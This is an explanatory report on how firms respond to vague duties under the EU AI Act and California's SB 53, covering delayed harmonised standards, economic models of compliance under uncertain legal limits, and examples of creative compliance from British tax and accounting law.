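# How firms behave under vague AI rules and late technical standards

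## What do the AI rules require, and what is still undefined?

The European Union regulates artificial intelligence mainly through the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). The AI Act binds companies that sell AI systems in the EU, wherever they are based, and many organisations that use them. It has applied in stages since February 2025, and the last stage begins in August 2028. Many of its duties are worded in general terms. For example, a system must be accurate to an "appropriate" level, and the remaining risk must be "acceptable". Lawmakers expected technical standards to supply the detail, as they already do for toys, lifts and medical devices, but those standards are more than a year late. Until they are ready, firms face ambiguous obligations, which are legal duties worded so that a firm can't tell in advance what conduct would satisfy them. California's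 law on the most advanced models, in force since January 2026, also leaves much undefined.

### How the AI Act works

The Act sorts AI systems by the risk their use poses. The overview page in the European Commission's *AI Act* series lists four risk levels. The highest covers nine banned practices, including social scoring and scraping faces from the internet to build recognition databases. The lowest covers most AI, which the law leaves alone. Some systems in between have only transparency duties, such as marking synthetic images. Of the systems the Act allows, high-risk ones face the strictest requirements. A system can be classed as high-risk because its use is on a list in the Act (Annex III), which includes CV-sorting software, exam scoring and credit scoring, or because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already covers (Annex I), such as the AI in a surgical robot.

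The high-risk duties follow the pattern of product safety law. Under Articles 9 to 15, the maker (the "provider") must manage risks, control the quality of its training data, write technical documentation, keep logs, give users instructions, make human oversight possible, and reach a certain level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Article 17 also requires a quality management system. Before the product goes on sale, it must be checked against these requirements, and the provider must sign a declaration that it conforms. The provider does the check itself for most of the listed uses, but an outside assessor (a "notified body") does it for some biometric systems and many regulated products.

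The law has a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks. The Parliament and the member states' governments added it during negotiations. Every provider of such a model must document it and have a copyright policy. If the model poses "systemic risk", the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. By default, a model counts as posing systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaching them until August 2026.

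The fines are large enough to matter to any company. Article 99 caps the fine for a banned practice at €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, and the fine for breaching the high-risk duties at €15 million or 3%. Article 101 sets the same 3% cap for general-purpose models. For small firms, the cap is the lower of the two amounts. An amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), extended this lower cap to companies that have just outgrown the definition of a small business.

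### The open words

Article 9 requires a provider to reduce its system's remaining risk until it "is judged to be acceptable", but does not specify an acceptable level. Article 14 requires that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", which could mean a trained operator with a stop button or a clerk who approves 400 recommendations a day. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level", and whether a risk is systemic depends on whether its impact is "significant".

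Article 15 is the most instructive, because accuracy is harder to measure than it sounds. A high-risk system must achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". Suppose a developer sells a program that reads CVs and draws up shortlists, and 100 of the 1,000 applicants for a job are suitable. A program that shortlists nobody makes 100 mistakes, so it is 90% accurate. A program that shortlists 150 people, including 80 of the suitable ones, makes 90 mistakes (70 unsuitable people shortlisted and 20 suitable ones missed), so it is 91% accurate. The ordinary measure of accuracy barely separates the two programs, although the first is useless and the second might be rather good.

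The developer therefore needs a better measure, and Article 15 does not name one. It also does not specify whether suitable applicants are the people a recruiter would have picked or the people who would have done the job well. The second group mostly can't be observed, since nobody learns how a rejected applicant would have performed. The basis for comparison is also undefined. A program could be better than a tired human recruiter but worse than the best rival product, or do well overall but badly for applicants over fifty. The developer has to make these choices because it must print its accuracy figures in the instructions for use, but the Act sets no minimum. On measurement, Article 15 only has the Commission encourage others to develop benchmarks.

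Lawmakers had a decent reason to write the rules this way. No single number could suit both a CV sorter and a surgical robot, and any number set in 2024 would probably be out of date by now. The European Parliament and Council used similarly open wording in the 2026 amendment, which bans AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent. If an image generator could foreseeably be misused in this way, its provider must have "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" to stay within the law. According to the preamble, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, and each provider must decide for itself what "sufficiently" means.

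### What a harmonised standard would add

A harmonised standard is a technical standard that a European standards body writes at the Commission's request and that the Commission then cites in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette. According to the Commission's reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the Commission sends a request to one or more of three recognised bodies, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, whose committees draft the text. The Commission reviews the result and, if satisfied, adopts a decision to publish the standard's reference. Who sits on the committees is contested, and the Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) is the latest call for more openness about their work.

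Firms don't have to follow harmonised standards, but those that do gain a presumption of conformity, which means authorities take them to meet the duties the standard covers unless someone shows otherwise. In its revised request for AI standards, the European Commission limited this presumption to the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that a given standard, or part of one, covers.

A good standard on accuracy would give the developer of the CV program a procedure to follow. It might prescribe which measures to use, how to build the test set and how often to repeat the test. An authority that disliked the outcome would then have to explain why following the procedure was not enough. Without a standard, the developer has to argue that its own choices were appropriate, and it learns whether the argument works only if an authority or a court examines them.

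Some manufacturers stand to gain even more from standards. EU law on certain products lets a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it has applied harmonised standards. For products that contain high-risk AI, the European Parliament and Council allow this only if the manufacturer has also applied either AI standards that cover all the high-risk requirements or "common specifications", a substitute that the Commission can write itself. Until one or the other exists, these manufacturers have to pay for an outside assessment.

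### The missed deadlines and the new ones

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for the high-risk standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act was published, so the committees began work before its text was final. The standards bodies missed the first deadline of April 2025, according to the timeline in the *AI Act* briefing by the European Parliament's research service (last updated October 2026). The Commission revised the request in June 2025 and gave them until August, but they missed that deadline too.

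The high-risk requirements were to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU legislators agree to delay for high-risk AI rules* (2026). In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing both dates. The Parliament gave its final approval in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and said in its press release, *AI Act* (2026), that the postponement was meant to prevent legal uncertainty. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products.

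The amending regulation is dated 8 July 2026. The Parliament's research service gives 29 May as the date of adoption, which cannot be right because the Parliament had not yet voted. The regulation appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July, so a provider of hiring software got legal certainty about the delay six days before its original deadline. Hogan Lovells had advised companies in May to keep preparing regardless.

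The European Parliament and Council explained the delay by citing missing standards and guidance and the slow creation of national authorities, which together threatened to raise compliance costs by more than the benefit of keeping the original date. They also told the Commission to have the supporting material ready "in due time", which doesn't specify a date.

By October 2026 there was one harmonised standard under the AI Act, EN 18286 on quality management systems. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* dates its adoption by the standards bodies to 12 July 2026 and its citation in the Official Journal to 14 October. During the three months this last step took, a company could buy and follow the standard without getting the presumption of conformity. No second AI Act standard appears to have been harmonised by early December.

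EN 18286 also leaves the hardest questions unanswered. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as one part of a broader suite, setting out how an organisation in any sector should define, implement and maintain a quality management system. Such a system consists of procedures that settle, for example, who approves a change, who keeps which records and what happens after a complaint. The developer of the CV program can now organise its compliance department with some confidence, but it still does not know how accurate the program has to be.

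### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested standards for general-purpose models. Lawmakers treated missing standards as a reason to postpone the high-risk duties, but they left the duties for general-purpose models in force, and providers have faced possible fines since August 2026.

These providers instead have the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while its chapter on safety and security is for those whose models pose systemic risk. A company that signs the safety chapter agrees to write a safety framework, which states which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them, and to publish at least a summary. The company must consider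 four risks in particular: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, loss of human control over the model, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation of people. It decides in advance how much risk it will accept, tests the model against that level, and reports to the AI Office, the Commission's supervisory unit for AI, when it releases the model.

This is far more specific than Article 55, but each company proposes its own level of acceptable risk, and other parts of the Code also need interpreting. Under Commitment 8, providers agree to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk (oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance), to give the people responsible enough money, staff and computing power, and to promote "a healthy risk culture". Fifteen months after the Code appeared, the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI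 Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how to interpret that one commitment. It applies the methods lawyers use on statutes, examines practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with a checklist.

A provider may rely on the Code to demonstrate that it meets its duties, if the Commission has assessed the Code as adequate. But signing the Code does not bring a presumption of conformity, so the authority does not have to start by assuming that the provider complies. The Act attaches that presumption to harmonised standards, which go through a formal request, review and citation. The Code went through none of these steps. The Act originally also let the Commission give a code general validity across the EU by a formal act. The European Parliament and Council removed that power in 2026, on the ground that codes have only "limited legal effect".

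### California's SB 53

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers of models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, and it puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model, and notify the state's Office of Emergency Services of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation. It focuses on catastrophic risk, roughly the risk of an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage. SB 53 has fewer words like "appropriate" than the AI Act because it leaves more to the developer, who sets the thresholds for danger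 and describes how the framework takes account of existing standards and "industry-consensus best practices". A developer can therefore know quite precisely what it has promised, but the law gives little basis for judging whether those promises are enough.

### Four kinds of uncertainty

People who complain that AI rules are unclear may mean any of four kinds of uncertainty, and a firm may respond differently to each. The CV program's accuracy problem is uncertainty about what the words in the rules mean. A harmonised standard would reduce that kind but do little about the other three.

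A firm may also not know whether the rule covers it. The European Parliament and Council conceded in 2026 that the Act's original definition of a "safety component" had not been clear enough for providers to tell whether their systems were high-risk. The new definition rests largely on the system's intended purpose, which the provider states. A provider whose system falls under one of the listed high-risk uses may also conclude that it poses no significant risk and is therefore not high-risk, as long as the provider documents that assessment and registers the system. The Act called for guidelines on classification by February 2026, but Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act* (2026), a law firm's note from June of that year, reported only a draft. A developer can tell much more easily whether SB 53 covers it, because it can count its revenue and the computing operations used in training.

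It is also uncertain when a duty begins. The deadline moved by sixteen months only six days before it was due to take effect, so a firm might reasonably suspect that it may move again. The Act also exempts systems already on the market when the high-risk duties start, until their design changes significantly. Under the 2026 amendment, if one unit is sold before that date, the exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. A hiring program that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the requirements for years. But a developer that retrains the program every month has to judge whether any retraining counts as a significant change.

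Finally, a firm cannot know how likely regulators are to check its compliance. Several national authorities were set up late. The AI Office alone supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the 2026 amendment lets it inspect premises, make a company's commitments binding and impose penalty payments for each day a company fails to comply. Nobody can say yet how often it will use these powers, although *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported in November that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. The AI Office has five years from an infringement to act, so in 2032 it could still examine a firm's 2028 guess about what "appropriate" means. By then the standards may well exist, and the guess may look careless.

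From outside a company, it is easy to confuse uncertainty about what a rule requires with uncertainty about when it applies. If a company holds back a product in Europe in the spring of 2026, the cause could be the wording of Article 15 of the EU AI Act, or that nobody knew whether the article would apply that August.

### What a firm can do about it

Most of what firms do when a duty is unclear falls into seven responses. The table pairs each response with a sign that an outsider could in principle observe, because firms rarely say they are gaming a rule and describe nearly everything they do as a commitment to safety.

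| Response | What the firm does | Observable test |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming (creative compliance) | Arranges its conduct to satisfy the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose | The product's legal class changes after a rewording or a restructuring, and customers go on using it as before |
| Symbolic compliance | Creates policies, posts and documents that signal obedience and change little | New documents and job titles appear, while tests, product settings and release decisions stay the same |
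| Minimal compliance | Does the least it can defend as meeting the duty, without restructuring to escape it | Its measures stop where the text or the official guidance stops, and move when the guidance moves |
| Waiting | Puts off spending or a launch until the meaning or the date is clearer | Budgets, hiring or launch dates shift when the legal deadline shifts |
| Withdrawal | Takes a product off the market, or never offers it there | The product is on sale elsewhere and absent where the rule applies |
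| Overcompliance | Takes more care than the law requires, or than is worth its cost, for fear of an unclear line | It drops harmless features or adds checks nobody asked for, and relaxes once guidance removes the doubt |
| Safety investment | Spends money to change how it builds, tests, secures or releases a system, so that the risk of harm falls | Measured failures fall, or a bad test result delays or stops a release |

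Some of these responses are similar. The developer of the CV program is complying minimally if it picks the most lenient accuracy measure it could defend to an inspector. It is gaming the rules if it rewrites the manual to call the program a formatting aid, knowing that customers will keep using it to reject applicants. A safety framework could be symbolic compliance or part of a real safety investment. Reading it is not enough to tell which; one has to find out whether its requirements delayed a model's release or changed its safeguards. Waiting looks the same as withdrawal unless the product is eventually released. A company can also respond in several of these ways at once, for example when its engineers handle one duty and its lawyers another.

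The test for safety investment can show that a firm made its system safer, but not that the law was the reason. Developers tested models for dangerous capabilities before either law applied to them, and customers, insurers and the fear of scandal also give firms reasons to invest in safety. More convincing evidence would be a safeguard that a firm adds when the duty starts, or one that it builds only for users in the EU.

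## What does economics predict when a firm cannot tell where the legal line is?

A firm that can't tell where the legal line is may take too little care or too much, depending on how uncertain the line is, how the penalty is calculated, and how likely anyone is to enforce the rule.

### A firm facing an unknown limit

The standard model comes from *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission. The journal version is *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards* (Craswell and Calfee, 1986).

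Let x be the amount of risk a firm leaves in its product. For the developer of the CV program, a higher x means less testing and a program that rejects suitable applicants more often. The firm's benefit, B(x), rises with x because testing costs money, but each further unit of risk adds less than the one before. The harm to other people, L(x), rises faster as x grows. Society does best at x*, where one more unit of risk adds as much to the firm's benefit as to the harm to others, so that B'(x*) = L'(x*).

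The law permits risk up to a level z. A firm above z pays for all the harm it causes, and a firm at or below z pays nothing. If z equals x* and everyone knows it, the firm chooses x*. Taking less risk would reduce its benefit without reducing what it pays, and taking more would make it pay for all the harm it causes.

Now suppose the firm must choose x before it learns z. Write F(x) for the chance that the limit turns out to be below x, which is the chance that the firm is liable. A firm that cares only about its average profit maximises

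B(x) − F(x)L(x).

The slope of this expression is B'(x) − F(x)L'(x) − F'(x)L(x). At x*, B' and L' are equal, so the slope there is

[1 − F(x*)]L'(x*) − F'(x*)L(x*).

The firm gains by taking more risk than is best for society (undercompliance) if the result is positive, and by taking less (overcompliance) if it is negative.

The first term comes from the chance of escaping liability. The firm pays for extra harm only if it is found liable, so it ignores part of that harm, which pushes it towards more risk. The second term pushes it towards less risk, because a slightly safer product is slightly less likely to be over the limit, and a firm that stays under the limit pays no damages. Earlier work on deterrence mostly missed this effect because it treated the chance of punishment as something only the police could change.

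The second term disappears if violators pay only for the harm above the permitted level, L(x) − L(z). A firm just over the line then owes almost nothing, so it gains little by getting back under it. The slope at x* reduces to [1 − F(x*)]L'(x*), which is positive whenever the firm has any chance of escaping liability, so the firm undercomplies.

Schwartz (1998), in *Legal Error*, explains this second way of counting with an example from the legal scholar Marcel Kahan. A cricket ground needs a fence, and the best height, weighing cost against injuries, is ten feet, but the courts mistakenly require eleven. If the owner is liable only for injuries that an eleven-foot fence would have prevented, the owner will still build ten feet, because the last foot costs more than the injuries it prevents. Courts can apply this rule when they can tell which balls would have cleared the higher fence. When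 they can't, Schwartz thinks they often hold the violator liable for all the injuries. A court would struggle to work out which rejected applicants a better CV-screening program would have shortlisted, so full liability may be the more realistic assumption for CV screening.

### A worked example

Suppose B(x) = 20x − x² and L(x) = x². Then B' = 20 − 2x and L' = 2x, which are equal at x* = 5. Suppose also that the firm believes the limit follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution centred on 5, so the authority is as likely to be too strict as too lenient. The table shows the firm's best choice as that distribution widens.

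| Standard deviation of the limit | Choice if liable for all harm | Chance of being liable | Average profit | Choice if liable only for harm above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (limit known) | 5.0 | 0% | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 16% | 66.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 4.6 | 34% | 63.5 | 5.7 |
| 2 | 5.0 | 50% | 62.5 | 5.9 |
| 4 | 5.5 | 55% | 63.1 | 6.2 |

(The middle columns, on liability and profit, belong to the rule under which the violator pays for all harm.)

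With a standard deviation of 1, the firm takes more care than society wants and is still liable a third of the time. With a standard deviation of 4, a little extra care hardly changes its chance of being liable, so it takes more risk than society wants. The firm switches from too much care to too little just below 2. Under this harm function, the switch always happens when the standard deviation is about 40% of x*, so if the best level of risk is close to zero, even a small absolute amount of vagueness causes undercompliance. Calfee and Craswell reach the same conclusion with a simpler harm function, in which x is the probability of an accident.

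Schwartz reads the literature as showing that firms will overcomply unless opinions about the proper level of care vary widely. Calfee and Craswell also show that risk-averse firms lean further towards overcompliance. A regulator could try to offset overcompliance or undercompliance by moving the nominal limit, but the firm's choice will usually move by less than the limit does.

All this assumes that someone always brings a case. If that happens only with probability p, the firm expects to pay pF(x)L(x), and the slope at x* becomes [1 − pF(x*)]L'(x*) − pF'(x*)L(x*). With a standard deviation of 1, overcompliance disappears once p falls below about 0.67. At p = 0.5 the firm chooses about 5.5. At p = 0.25 it chooses about 8, where it is almost certainly breaking the rule and the limit barely affects its choice. A prediction of overcompliance under the AI Act therefore depends on a guess about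 how often authorities will open cases.

The likelihood of enforcement may also depend on how a firm behaves. Schwartz notes that victims sue only when their chances of winning justify the cost, so a more careful firm faces fewer suits and has a better chance of winning each one. This restores some of the incentive to be careful.

The predictions change again for duties that a firm either meets or doesn't, such as registering a system. A firm can't protect itself by doing more than such a duty requires. Suppose a firm that complies is wrongly punished with probability a, and a firm that violates the rule escapes punishment with probability b. Complying then lowers the expected penalty by only (1 − a − b) times the sanction, so both kinds of error weaken the reason to comply.

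### Settling the content now or later

Vagueness is partly a choice about when to settle what a law requires. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, defines a "rule" as a law whose content is settled before people act, and a "standard" as one whose content is settled afterwards, when someone judges a case. For example, a rule might list the chemicals that a factory may not release into the water, while a standard might ban "hazardous" releases and leave a court to decide which chemicals those are. Confusingly, a harmonised standard under the AI Act is a set of rules in Kaplow's terms.

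*Legal Uncertainty as a Welfare Enhancing Screen* (Lang, 2016) summarizes Kaplow's earlier work, which holds that detailed rules cost more to write than vague ones but less to follow and enforce. Writing the detail in advance therefore makes sense when many firms will face the same question. Hiring software looks like such a case, since otherwise every developer has to hire lawyers to interpret the word "appropriate". The argument is weaker for the most advanced models. *From Principles to Rules* (2024), which applies this debate to frontier AI, points out that only a handful of developers can be at the frontier at once. A detailed rule for so few companies saves less work and may be obsolete before they have used it much.

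Kaplow distinguishes rules from standards by how much content firms and judges have in advance, regardless of the wording. If everyone knows that a court will rely on a particular government study, a ban on "hazardous" releases works almost like a list of banned substances. Guidance or a Code of Practice could make the AI Act similarly specific. But if the high-risk duties apply before the technical standards are ready, firms face what Kaplow calls a standard, whatever lawmakers intended.

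Kaplow also considers which firms will find out what the law requires. Firms with little to gain from an activity may give it up, even though it might have been legal. Firms with a lot to gain may go ahead without checking. Firms in between pay for the information and act on it. Applied to AI, this suggests that the firms spending most on legal advice may not have the most dangerous products, and that some firms will withdraw products without finding out whether they had to.

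### When vagueness hurts the firm

Calfee and Craswell asked how much care a firm takes. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, asked whether uncertainty makes the firm worse off. They distinguish four kinds of uncertainty: what the law means, the facts of a case, the chance of detection and the size of the sanction.

The paper's example is a small livestock farm under the US Clean Water Act. The farm faces heavier regulation if an authority decides that it is a "significant contributor of pollutants", and it has to choose how much waste to capture before it knows what "significant" means. If the authority pursues the worst offenders first, the farm is more likely to be pursued when it misses a strict limit by a wide margin, but it gains nothing extra from clearing a lenient limit by a wide margin. A wider range of possible limits therefore raises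 the expected penalty without a matching reward. The farm can adjust how much waste it captures, but it had already chosen its best level, so a small adjustment recovers very little.

The same holds when sanctions rise with the seriousness of the violation. When neither feature is present, the effect on profit can be positive or negative. In the worked example, average profit falls from 75 to 62.5 as the standard deviation rises to 2, then rises slightly when the standard deviation reaches 4, because a firm above the middle of the range benefits when lenient readings become more likely.

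Uncertainty about detection or the size of the sanction does no harm if it is unrelated to the firm's conduct, the average stays the same and the firm cares only about averages. An AI developer in that position should be willing to pay for a clearer definition of "appropriate", but not for news about next year's inspection budget. Baker and Raskolnikov's summary of *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* on the CLS Blue Sky Blog cites a survey of 2,580 businesses in 35 jurisdictions, in which three quarters said they would accept higher taxes in exchange for clarity about acceptable tax planning. That fits the theory, although the businesses did not have to act on their answers.

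In *Uncertainty, Complexity, and Regulatory Design*, Muchmore (2016) argues that calls for legal certainty usually favor some parties over others, and that who gains is often their real concern. Muchmore also thinks that steady, moderate uncertainty is likely to do less damage than large swings. The last-minute postponement of the AI Act's high-risk duties was a large swing.

Baker and Raskolnikov found that firms gain from vagueness in one situation, when they need advance permission from a cautious regulator. Such a regulator approves only proposals that fall comfortably within the legal limit. Vagueness means the limit could turn out to be very lenient or very strict. A very lenient limit would allow more proposals to be approved, while a very strict one would do the firm little harm, since it would probably have been refused anyway. The AI Act's outside assessments, which some products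 must pass before sale, resemble this arrangement. A maker of medical devices might therefore mind vague wording less than a maker of hiring software, which usually checks its own product and waits to see whether an authority disagrees.

### When vagueness helps everyone else

Two newer models show that vagueness can be good for society, because firms know things about themselves that regulators don't.

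Lang's example is an EU competition rule that exempts certain contracts between firms whose market shares are below 30%. Market shares are hard to measure, so the authority might judge a firm with 25% to be over the limit, or a firm with 35% to be under it. If the limit were perfectly clear, every firm below it would use the contracts and no firm above it would, regardless of how much it stood to gain. With uncertainty, firms just below the limit don't use the contracts if they have little to gain, and firms just above it do if they have a lot to gain. The firms' choices then reflect gains that the authority can't see. This result depends on the authority having put the limit in the right place and on each firm knowing its own position.

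Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci (2024), in *Differentiation through Legal Uncertainty*, consider firms whose costs of care differ. If the required level of care is known, firms with very different costs all settle on that level. If it is uncertain, their levels of care vary, and firms with lower costs take more care. They call this "smoothing". They also describe "projection", in which a firm that doesn't know what counts as reasonable judges partly by its own situation. If care is cheap for the firm, it assumes that care is cheap for others too, and that the law demands a lot. Similarly, a developer with a large testing team might read "appropriate" more strictly than a start-up with two engineers. That would be useful if testing really is cheaper for the large developer, but less so if the start-up's product is the dangerous one.

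Bubb and Dari-Mattiacci also cite work by Ederer and colleagues (2018) showing that an incentive scheme is harder to game when people don't know how much weight each measure carries. A developer that knew the exact accuracy test would be tempted to build a program that passes the test and does little else.

### Where the assumptions fail for AI

In the basic model, a violator pays an amount equal to the harm it causes, but the AI Act's maximum fines depend on worldwide turnover. For the same breach of the high-risk duties, a company with €50 billion in annual sales faces a fine of up to €1.5 billion, and one with €1 billion faces up to €30 million. Authorities can fine less than the maximum, and may well do so for minor breaches, but nothing ties the amount to the harm.

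Calfee and Craswell also analysed a fixed fine, the case in their paper closest to the AI rules. The firm weighs the extra benefit of more risk against the extra chance of paying the fine. In the worked example with a standard deviation of 1, a firm facing a fixed fine of 30 ignores the limit, chooses x = 10, where its benefit peaks, and pays the fine. A firm facing a fine of 60 chooses about 3.8, well below the best level of 5. No fixed fine produces a choice of 5 in this example. Incentives are most lopsided for a company that sells a lot worldwide and little in Europe, since the maximum fine reflects all its sales while the benefit of serving Europe reflects only some of them. Such a company might overcomply or decide not to sell in Europe.

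A firm also can't pay more than it has. *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026), on AI products that give legal help, repeats the economist Steven Shavell's point that a firm disregards any liability beyond its assets. Small providers often have little money, so even a large claim for damages may not change what they do. In the worked example, a firm with assets of 30 behaves like the one with a fixed fine of 30 and ignores the limit.

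How far this applies to the leading developers is less clear. Trout (2025) concluded in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a $20 billion liability, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover, but that many start-ups probably couldn't. The company figures date from mid-2025, and the biggest start-ups have grown a lot since. But no company's assets would cover the largest catastrophes that AI researchers worry about.

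The model also assumes that risk is a single number that the firm knows and the court can check. Court errors are a minor problem for the theory, because they affect incentives in much the same way as a vague limit. It is a bigger problem when the firm doesn't know the risk. The developer of the CV program doesn't know how many good candidates it rejects, and a developer of frontier models has no reliable figure for the chance that its model helps someone build a weapon. A firm that can't estimate x can't work out F(x). It may instead follow its competitors, or do whatever its lawyers can document.

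Trout considers competition a bigger problem than insolvency. Companies that expect an enormous reward for being first will spend on safety work that also helps sell the product, such as reducing made-up answers, and neglect the risk of rare disasters, which customers don't notice until one happens. Trout's evidence includes press reports of companies rushing tests for dangerous capabilities or finishing them after release, and a survey in which 70% of machine-learning researchers wanted safety research to get higher priority. Neither measures how much competition reduces care. Trout argues for compulsory insurance and works for a company that insures AI, but the distinction between everyday failures and rare disasters is plausible even without the press reports and survey.

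Competition can also raise safety spending. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. The agencies bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, and each can train it further on its own data. Competition generally makes them spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The supplier may spend too little, because it collects only part of the value its safety work creates for the agencies. A legal minimum for safety raises spending in this model, although a strict one cuts profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. The paper covers frequent, smaller errors that more training data can reduce, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks.

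The firm in Calfee and Craswell's model chooses once, before it learns the limit, but a real developer may be able to hold back its product until a technical standard appears. There is also little evidence on how firms choose. In 1998 Schwartz found no evidence on how often courts set the required level of care wrongly, or on how such errors affect behaviour. Laboratory experiments since then have mostly tested individuals rather than companies.

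## How do firms obey the words of a rule and defeat its purpose?

In the economic models, a firm that faces an unclear limit chooses only how much risk to take. Real firms can also rearrange a contract, a company or a product so that the limit no longer applies. When the British government proposed to charge value added tax (VAT) on heating fuel, some institutions, including student residences, sold their boilers to a separate company but kept them in the basement. The company bought the fuel, reclaimed the VAT as a business and sold the hot water back to the residence. There was no VAT on water, so neither the company nor the residence ended up paying the tax.

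The example comes from McBarnet's *When Compliance Is Not the Solution but the Problem* (2001), a working paper that draws on interviews with lawyers, accountants and regulators. McBarnet calls such conduct "creative compliance".

### Four responses to a law

McBarnet describes four ways of responding to a tax bill. People may pay willingly (committed compliance) or pay and complain (capitulative compliance). They may carry undeclared cash out of the country in a suitcase (non-compliance). Or they may have lawyers repackage their affairs so that the tax arguably doesn't apply (creative compliance). Creative compliance is much safer than non-compliance. A scheme may survive because nobody contests it. If a court does reject it, the taxpayer has lost an argument about the law and can usually avoid the penalties and stigma of fraud.

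Creative compliance has two causes in this account. The first is that law is open to interpretation, because legislators compromise, can't foresee every case, and use words that usually allow more than one reading. The second is an attitude that treats the law as material to work on, regardless of the policy behind it. Vague wording alone therefore doesn't produce gaming. Two developers can read the same Article 15 of the AI Act, and one may ask its engineers how accurate the product needs to be while the other asks its lawyers what the article doesn't forbid. The second approach takes money or expertise, and McBarnet found it routine among household-name companies.

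Firms with this attitude look for gaps, exemptions and precise rules. They use a gap to argue that the law doesn't forbid what they are doing, as with the boilers. They fit their activity to the description in an exemption. When a rule is precise, they can work out how to stay just within it. British financial firms, for example, avoided national insurance, a payroll contribution, by paying bonuses in shares. After the government extended the contribution to anything traded on a recognised exchange, firms paid bonuses in fine wine, which wasn't traded on one but which employees could turn into cash at once.

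### The orphan subsidiary

A parent company must include its subsidiaries' profits and debts in its accounts, so that investors and lenders can see everything it controls. Under the British Companies Act 1985, company B was a subsidiary of company A if A owned more than half of B's equity or controlled the composition of B's board. If A controlled B without meeting either test, B could borrow heavily or take on a risky venture without making the group's accounts look less healthy. That helped the share price, the managers' performance pay and the group's ability to borrow more.

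One of the simplest ways to build such an "orphan subsidiary" used two classes of shares, each making up half of the total. A took the ordinary shares and its bank took the preference shares. A therefore owned exactly half of B, and the legal threshold was more than half. A and the bank also appointed half of the directors each, so A did not control the composition of the board either. But each of A's directors had two votes and each of the bank's had one, so on a board of four, A's side had four votes and the bank's side had two. A could win any vote, while B's debts stayed out of A's accounts.

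A successful prosecution had helped to create the device. In the Argyll case of 1981, a court convicted company directors who had included in their group accounts a company they had not yet fully acquired, though they argued that they already controlled it in practice. The Department of Trade then stated that companies must keep strictly to the legal definitions. Firms with orphan subsidiaries could then argue that the law required them to keep these companies out of their accounts.

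### How broad principles erode

Lawmakers can respond to this kind of gaming by replacing precise definitions with broad principles. McBarnet agrees that precise rules are easier to game, but found that principles tend to lose their force.

British accounting regulators relied on principles more than most. Their standard FRS 5 told companies to report the substance of their transactions, whatever the legal form. Writing it took nine years and four drafts, because critics attacked it as too vague, too uncertain and impractical. Firms also wanted to know how the principle would apply to particular transactions, so the regulators supplied detailed examples, which some accountants began to treat as new rules.

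Something similar happened in tax law. In the Ramsay case, British judges disregarded a circular series of loans and share deals that a taxpayer had arranged to create an artificial loss. They observed that the deals had no business purpose and were "all over by lunch". Designers of later schemes added a business purpose, recorded it carefully in minutes and made the deals take longer.

Something similar could happen under the AI Act. The Commission's 2026 report on one commitment in the Code of Practice ends with a checklist, which will help companies that want to manage risk well but also those that want to do no more than they have to.

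Fear of liability can also turn a principle into a rule. Schwarcz (2009), in *The 'Principles' Paradox*, argues that people who face unpredictable liability will follow the most conservative reading of a principle, especially if they have enough money to be worth suing. They then act as if bound by a rule that nobody intended to write. One firm could overcomply in this way while another searches the same principle's guidance for loopholes.

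Enforcement was weak as well. The Financial Reporting Review Panel, which began work in 1991, could ask a court to make directors pay personally for correcting their accounts. It announced that it would use the overriding principle that accounts must give "a true and fair view" against companies that followed only the letter of the rules. Ten years later it had never done so. It had used FRS 5 once, against a small company, and had taken nobody to court. It had mostly questioned companies that invoked the true-and-fair principle to depart from a detailed rule, which may have taught firms that the rules mattered more than the principle.

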